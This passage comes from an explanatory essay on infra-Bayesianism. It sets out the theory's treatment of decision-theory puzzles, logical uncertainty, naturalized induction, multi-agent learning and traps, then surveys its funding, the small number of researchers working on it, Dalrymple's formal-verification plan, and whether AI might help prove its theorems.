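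Functional decision theory gets all of Gelb's examples right, including the one where infra-Bayesianism fails. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed. Gelb describes the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to functional decision theory that can run as code in a learning agent. But Kosoy argued in 2025 that functional decision theory is not properly defined, because it is unclear how to work out what would follow if the agent's procedure gave a different output.

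Kosoy also acknowledged that, in her theory, adding the same amount to every loss can change what the agent chooses. This happens because a branch that disappears always counts as zero loss, however large the losses are elsewhere. She knows of a version without this oddity but thinks it is incompatible with learning, because a tiny change in a probability can abruptly change the agent's choices.

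Some readers doubted that the theory added anything. Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (May 2022) explained the Nirvana trick, and one reader thought the trick just disguised an evidential agent who was certain that the predictor never errs. The reply was that this is true in Newcomb's problem but not in counterfactual mugging, where the evidential agent refuses to pay.

Another reader objected to Kosoy's focus on repeated games, because many people value theories like functional decision theory for their advice about problems that occur only once. Kosoy answered that an agent needs some way to gather evidence about which problem it faces, and that repetition is the simplest. She also thinks an agent could get the same benefit by rehearsing a problem in thought, but this idea depends on unfinished work.

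The blog post *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (November 2025), written by someone who finds the claim plausible, also criticizes leading researchers as "bizarrely uninterested" in the details of implementation. The 2026 implementation did solve Newcomb's problem, but its agent knew from the start how the predictor worked.

### Reasoning about logic

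Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own program should already know what it will do. A real agent has to be uncertain about calculations it hasn't carried out and consider actions it may be able to prove it won't take.

Demski tests theories of this with a puzzle called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and its system of logic is inconsistent. The agent reasons that if it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would stay put. Crossing anyway would then mean that its logic was inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent has now shown that if it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, a system of logic that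 can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. So the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion and stays put, even though the bridge is safe.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski argued that the puzzle is only interesting for agents that "respect logic", meaning they give probability 1 to whatever they have proved and 0 to whatever they have refuted. He thought infra-Bayesianism did not respect logic in this sense and saw no clear way to change that.

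Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski didn't have one, and didn't want to call such an agent defective. He meant that the puzzle is uninteresting for an agent that doesn't respect logic. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, the closest equivalent is a troll that punishes exploration, which is merely unfair. He found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cope with Troll Bridge because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that failed it. But this would not explain how to reason correctly about the bridge. He thought anyone interested in reasoning about hypothetical actions should want that explanation, though he didn't claim it was likely to be necessary for alignment.

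Demski and Kosoy were therefore using different standards. Kosoy judged an agent by how well it performs, and Demski had not shown a failure by that measure. Even a perfect record at the bridge would not have settled the question for Demski. Kosoy suggested studying the puzzle with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, but did not know what the result would be.

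Her main answer on logic was an extension she then called Turing reinforcement learning. Besides interacting with the outside world, the agent has a computer on which it can run programs and observe their outputs, so it learns about mathematics much as it learns about anything else. It has Knightian uncertainty about results it hasn't seen. To consider what would happen if a program returned 0, it keeps only the possibilities in which the program does so.

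Demski agreed that this might deal with uncertainty about logic, but he wanted a theory that allowed more ways of changing one's mind. For example, someone may sleep on a decision and wake up with a firmer opinion, without being able to name any new evidence. Kosoy replied that the results of computations can serve as the evidence the person can't name. Demski preferred a theory that didn't have to specify where such changes came from. His model was logical induction, which treats beliefs as market prices and counts them as rational if no trader in a certain class can exploit them. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about traders it will never meet, and Demski agreed that this was a weakness.

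He also pointed out that logical induction eventually learns every partial pattern its traders can detect, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner is only guaranteed to do as well as its most useful law allows. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent guesses the bits of a sequence, and its laws are "every second bit is 0" and "every third bit is 0". If both are true, it is guaranteed to guess half the bits correctly. Using both laws together would guarantee two thirds, but the agent gets that guarantee only if it also has a law that combines them.

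Neither Kosoy nor Demski persuaded the other. Kosoy said she would be convinced by a theory that kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed a wider range of goals. Demski conceded that logical induction was not that theory, but suspected that a broader one would contain both. In 2023 Kosoy added that the guarantees of logical induction concern beliefs, not success in achieving goals, and give no useful information about how fast the agent learns. Her own extension is supposed to improve on both points, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents it as a direction for research.

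### Finding oneself in the physical world

The problem of naturalized induction is how an agent that is part of the physical world can use its sensor data to judge theories of physics, which describe particles and fields rather than sensor data.

In the standard model of an agent, the agent is outside its environment, and each hypothesis must predict its observations directly. A physical theory therefore needs extra rules to translate particles into, say, the pixels of a camera, and these rules are extremely complicated. Kosoy gave Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI considers the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and that one of the constants of nature then changes. A physicist would dismiss this because covering a camera with a towel has no special significance in physics. But "all pixels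 are black" is a very simple condition on the AI's observations, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses finds it fairly reasonable.

An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent instead has hypotheses about the whole universe and about the results of computations. It knows its own program and looks for places where the universe is running it. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines two cases: its program, given a red room as input, decides to raise the left hand, or it decides to raise the right. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the universe is running the program with that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room. If the world would look the same, the agent can't be sure that the program is running with that input.

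About a year after publication, Kosoy had found no new problems with physicalism, but had made little progress on the open ones because she had mostly worked on bandits. Physicalism was still her best guess about naturalized induction, and about the kind of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become. Her strongest objection to it was the monotonicity principle, which Ogren's 2025 version removes, though with some drawbacks.

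Other assessments depend partly on what people think of Physicalist Superimitation, Kosoy's alignment proposal, which relies on physicalism. Matolcsi noted this dependence in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and referred readers to his criticism of physicalism. Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, reviewed the same post and called the proposal promising. He valued it mainly as a proof of concept, because it showed that work on basic questions about agency could lead to new ideas for alignment.

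Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives a precise answer to what it means for an agent to find itself in a universe. It has no learning theory yet, so it doesn't show that an agent could learn which universe it is in. The article that introduced it also left out an explicit prior that favors simple universes, though Kosoy told Filan that constructing one wouldn't be hard.

### Agents that model one another

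If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes. So learners that model one another are usually in a non-realizable setting.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had already proposed a solution based on reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that Kusum later used for prediction. Kosoy objects that there are many such oracles and every agent must use the same one, as if someone had designed the agents to be compatible.

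A law avoids the loop because it can describe the rules of the game and leave the other player's moves open. An agent that learns such a law is guaranteed the most it could secure against the worst possible opponent. Kosoy called this result "rather disappointing". In the earlier example of two partners who each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, the most an agent can secure is 1 a turn, by defecting, so the guarantee holds even if both defect forever. The agent also gets this guarantee without learning anything about how its partner thinks.

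Kosoy's more ambitious idea is infra-Bayesian haggling, which Hanna Gabor described in a post in May 2024. Kosoy claimed that haggling agents converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. Mutual defection is not efficient, since both players would earn more by cooperating. But the claim holds only in a limit, and under assumptions about the learning algorithm that Kosoy did not yet fully understand. She had not written out a full proof, and she expected the case with random events to be difficult.

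She also thought that haggling agents still seemed to proceed by trial and error, without forming a theory of the other player's mind. The problem is harder when agents that can read each other's source code meet only once and have to learn what source code means from earlier meetings with other agents. In 2022 she told Filan that she had no good solution for games with open source code, and around 2024 she had "only vague ideas" about this harder version. LessWrong's index page similarly describes the link to decision theory as natural but the applications to several agents as more speculative.

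### Traps

Many actions in the real world cause harm that can't be undone. Learning theory usually assumes that such traps don't exist, because an agent can't learn by trial and error if a single trial may do permanent damage.

Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that the environment has no traps. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi called traps a "big open question" for both kinds of learning theory and said infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to address it. The assumption limits what we can conclude about real agents from the regret bounds, but it would be unfair to count leaving traps unaddressed as a failed promise.

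Traps also cause a computational problem. An agent that can't learn by trial and error can still follow the policy that is best on average according to its prior. But with traps, approximating that policy is NP-hard even when the agent has only a few simple hypotheses, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* thought that people already show how to deal with traps. Evolution has made them afraid of cliff edges, after many deaths. Science lets them predict a danger and test the prediction without much harm, so they can find out whether a nuclear war would be a disaster without starting one. The commenter suggested poking unfamiliar objects with a stick. This works if the agent's model of the world is good enough for the agent to find a safe test.

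Kosoy's main hope is the "metacognitive agent", her later name for the agent with its own computer. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent can safely learn about computations by trial and error, then use what it learns to plan in a world where mistakes are permanent. In her simplified model, the agent studies its own beliefs by simulation and looks for a simple rule that marks some actions as safe. It then experiments only with those actions in the outside world.

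The model is limited because thinking can't replace missing evidence. In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, the agent could simulate both environments forever and still have a 50% chance of choosing wrongly. Kosoy accepts a more modest aim, which she calls "opportunistic". The agent should find and exploit any useful pattern in its current beliefs, such as a set of safe actions. The model is still a sketch, and Kosoy says only that an efficient learning algorithm for it "probably" exists.

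### How the five claims compare

In 2023 Kosoy said she didn't know how to get infra-Bayesianism's results on Newcomb-like problems and physicalism from any other approach to non-realizability. The theory's definitions are also most complete in these two areas.

| Problem | What exists | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | A general recipe and a theorem about optimal policies | Needs repetition and pseudocausality | Solved in a formal model |
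| Reasoning about logic | A way to represent uncertainty about computations | No result on Troll Bridge, and no finished learning theory | Only proposed |
| Naturalized induction | A definition of when the universe is running a program | No regret bounds | Partly solved |
| Agents that model one another | A guarantee against the worst opponent | No full proof that agents reach efficient outcomes | Partly solved |
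| Traps | A sketch of an agent that learns by simulation first | No proved guarantee | Only proposed |

The unfinished parts are connected because Kosoy relies on metacognitive agents to handle logic and traps, and to extend her results on repeated games to games played only once. In a funding proposal, she lists these agents as one of her group's main areas of work and says they could also explain symbolic reasoning and self-improvement. A good theorem about them would strengthen several of the claims, but if the idea fails, she will need new answers to all of these problems.

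## How few people work on it, and why?

Very few people are available to finish this work. Kosoy's research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consisted of just Kosoy and Appel when Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher. Her request on Manifund, a website where donors choose which proposed projects to fund, was for about a year of one person's salary, overheads and conference travel. It was online by March 2026 and raised nothing.

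The group's work had other funding. Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year, with money from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British government's research agency ARIA, and a donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a randomly drawn winner decides where the money goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy personally, not the group.

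The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows how CORAL compares with similar researchers. Twelve evaluators advised the funder Jaan Tallinn on $34.33 million of grants in 2025, and CORAL's share was 0.4%. Five other recipients work on agent foundations or related theory:

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
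| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 |

Together these grants make up about 5% of the total. The evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do, so the grants aren't a ranking of the researchers by quality. A group with money from elsewhere may need the next dollar less.

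The ARIA money came through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Kosoy led one of the programme's 22 theory projects, with Appel, David Manheim and Gergely Szucs. They were to work on infra-Bayesian regret bounds and on learning from hypotheses that are only partly specified. By August 2026 ARIA listed the project as closed, along with six of the others. It gave no reason, and the project may have reached its planned end. Unless Kosoy has found replacement funding, the group has lost one of its five sources of money.

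AI safety as a whole is not short of money. Kairos, which brings new people into the field, has raised $50 million for two years of work, enough to fund CORAL for 125 years at the rate Kosoy reported.

### The wider circle

Other people have worked on the theory for a few months or on a single project. Gelb, Gabor and Ogren each wrote up part of it, and Pathak worked with Kosoy on efficient algorithms. Kosoy has also mentored newcomers, including Matolcsi.

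Paul Rapoport, who has a doctorate in pure mathematics, has stayed longer than most. Rapoport is the Lorxus who rewrote the theory in new notation in 2023. In *Grant for Research into Infrabayesian Physicalism (GRIP)*, Rapoport asked donors on Manifund to pay for a clearer version of that rewrite. Rapoport also hoped to prove a result good enough for a prize from the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a nonprofit on whose board Kosoy served. With enough money, Rapoport and a colleague would also have built a learning agent that could solve puzzles like Troll Bridge. This request raised nothing either.

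Small grants have supported some of this work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* paid Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 in June 2022 to spend three months summarizing the theory. In October 2023 it paid Rapoport $9,000 for research on infra-Bayesian agents that play games in a population.

In 2026 Rapoport mentored Aryal and colleagues, the fourteen people who wrote the first implementation of infra-Bayesianism and the largest group yet to work on it. One was an independent researcher, and the others came from thirteen universities in at least six countries. All fourteen contributed equally. Kairos and SPAR, a mentoring programme, provided the funding and logistics. The group is seven times the size of CORAL, but it is too early to know how many will keep working on the theory.

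Agent foundations as a whole is also small. The organizers of a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency, held at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, planned for about 35 people. This is only a rough guide to the field's size, since not everyone in it would have attended.

### Dalrymple's plan

The most ambitious proposed use of infra-Bayesianism came from outside Kosoy's group. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, wants people to build a detailed formal model of the world with the help of AI. They would then train another AI inside the model and prove that the AI avoids certain kinds of harm. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan in 2023 in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread.

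The model would have to include competing scientific theories, and often nobody could say how probable each one is. Dalrymple therefore wanted it to be infra-Bayesian. If the model allows the set of distributions $\Lambda(\pi)$ when the AI follows policy $\pi$, a safety proof would have to show that

$$\max_{P\in\Lambda(\pi)} P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a policy has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident according to one theory and a 2% chance according to another. A Bayesian who considered the second theory only 10% likely would calculate an overall risk of 0.29% and approve the policy. The infra-Bayesian test would reject it. Neither method protects against a danger that nobody has put in the model, as Kolly and Segerie acknowledge.

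Kolly and Segerie saw two obstacles to using infra-Bayesianism in this way. The first was that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever run an infra-Bayesian simulation, so it was unclear whether a computer could handle one of this size. The second was that experts from many fields would have to check the model line by line, but by Kosoy's count only three people in the world fully understood the theory. So the shortage of people limits who can use the theory as well as how fast it develops.

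An early step in Davidad's alignment plan was to build a toy infra-Bayesian "Super Mario" and then apply the same methods to electricity grids. In the comments under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Matolcsi wrote that he had studied the theory under Kosoy for half a year and had no idea what this could mean. He had asked Kosoy, and she couldn't guess either. He was "very skeptical" because the only part of the plan he knew something about seemed to be nonsense.

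Another reader guessed that the step meant testing the plan's safety system inside a video game, and ARIA later invited proposals for prototypes in settings such as Atari games. That would explain the reference to "Super Mario" but not what would be infra-Bayesian about it. About two years after the post appeared, one of its two authors reviewed it and regretted that there were still no prototypes, which was the reviewer's main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers.

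Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme built on his ideas, and Kosoy's project was part of it. He has since become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director. In May 2026 ARIA narrowed the programme's focus to cybersecurity and tools for proving that AI-written software and other designs are correct, saying that AI had advanced faster than it expected. The new focus leaves no obvious role for infra-Bayesianism. But ARIA said the change of director would not affect existing theory contracts, so the new focus may be unrelated to the closure of Kosoy's project.

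### The mathematics and the time it takes

MATS's *Agent Foundations* shows how much Kosoy expected of newcomers in 2024. The programme matches aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. Kosoy's ideal candidates had already proved difficult original theorems, could make a vague idea rigorous, and knew the theory of computation, probability theory, topology and functional analysis. Applicants had to answer a set of mathematical problems. Those she accepted got an hour-long group video call each week, detailed comments on their drafts, and replies to written questions, usually within a day or two.

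Few people meet these requirements, and those who do have many other problems to choose from. Kosoy seems to have expected recruitment to be hard. The first risk she listed in her request on Manifund was that CORAL would not find a suitable researcher, and the second was that the person it hired would not be skilled enough, so more money would not have guaranteed a third member.

Learning the theory also takes a long time, as Matolcsi and the makers of the 2022 videos found. Kosoy herself entered the field slowly. She told Petillo that she had a long career in software, mostly in computer vision, and began alignment research in her free time. MIRI later paid for some of her work, but she could work on it full-time only after the Long-Term Future Fund also funded her.

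Some useful work seems to require less preparation, since the 2026 implementation avoids most of the heavy mathematics. A newcomer who can program may be able to contribute an experiment long before they can prove a new theorem about infinite histories.

### Pay and prizes

Some people have speculated that better pay would attract other people to the research. When Demski advertised in 2022 for someone to explain the theory, one commenter thought the salary could matter to undecided people. Another guessed that it might take $50,000 to $100,000 to get a few 100-hour tasks done.

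There is less evidence about what people want for themselves. One commenter said they probably wouldn't take on such a long and difficult project for the chance of a prize, especially if the winner depended on someone's subjective judgement. This is a reason to doubt that prizes like ALTER's can do as much as salaries to attract people to the work.

The two failed requests on Manifund show that a lack of money stopped or delayed particular projects. But most potential researchers never got as far as asking for a grant, so these requests are not enough to show that a lack of money is the main reason so few people work on the theory.

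### How much time is left

Work on basic theory is less attractive to people who expect dangerous AI soon. Around the end of 2023, Kosoy told Petillo that MIRI, which had spent most of its history on mathematical theory, had turned to public outreach and policy because it believed too little time was left to develop the theory.

Kosoy did not make that change. She thought dangerous AI was probably still decades away. She also argued that if regulation delayed it, theory would be the most important thing people could do with the extra time. She added that her skills were in mathematics, not policy.

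MIRI continued to support Kosoy's work. It funded her personally, which accounts for part of the $400,000, and commissioned Gelb's introduction to the theory. MIRI's change of direction probably did more to reduce the number of people working on similar problems, some of whom might have moved to infra-Bayesianism.

### Doubts about its value

Some people understand enough of the theory to begin work on it but doubt that it is worth the effort. The mathematician who gave up on the explanations in 2022 had become less excited about rigorous mathematical work on alignment. Matolcsi learned much more of the theory and came away with doubts about its relevance to real AI systems. MATS linked to his critical review in its description of Kosoy's project, so applicants could read the case against the theory before applying.

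These first-hand accounts come only from people who looked at the theory and then wrote about it. Someone who glanced at the first post and chose another field would usually leave no record. The accounts therefore can't show whether more people stay away because the theory is difficult or because they doubt it.

The two reasons also reinforce each other, because people need to understand the theory to judge whether it is valuable. In 2022 a reader asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, what he thought of infra-Bayesianism, having noticed that Kosoy considered it much more promising than MIRI's own research. The reader wrote that very few people could evaluate such claims, so there had been little discussion, although those who did discuss the theory seemed fairly impressed. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky answered. Funders and students probably have the same difficulty. If they wait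 for an expert's opinion before committing money or time, the number of experts will grow slowly.

### Could AI make up for the shortage?

AI may reduce the need for people who can prove theorems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure, though these projects are not about infra-Bayesianism.

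Kosoy asked her students to prove theorems and also to turn vague ideas into precise definitions. GPT-6 Astra's result is little evidence of whether the model can write such definitions, because Kosoy and Pathak had already defined the problem and given it their notes.

AI could be most useful where Kosoy has the definitions but has not had time to finish the proofs. She described an example to Filan on AXRP in 2022. In quantum mechanics, some quantities, such as a particle's position and momentum, can't be measured together. In her infra-Bayesian version, the universe measures all of them anyway. Taken separately, each quantity has its standard quantum-mechanical probabilities, but there is Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. Kosoy believed she could prove that an agent using this hypothesis would make all the usual predictions of quantum mechanics, but she had only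 sketched the proof and was completely confident of it only in some simple special cases.
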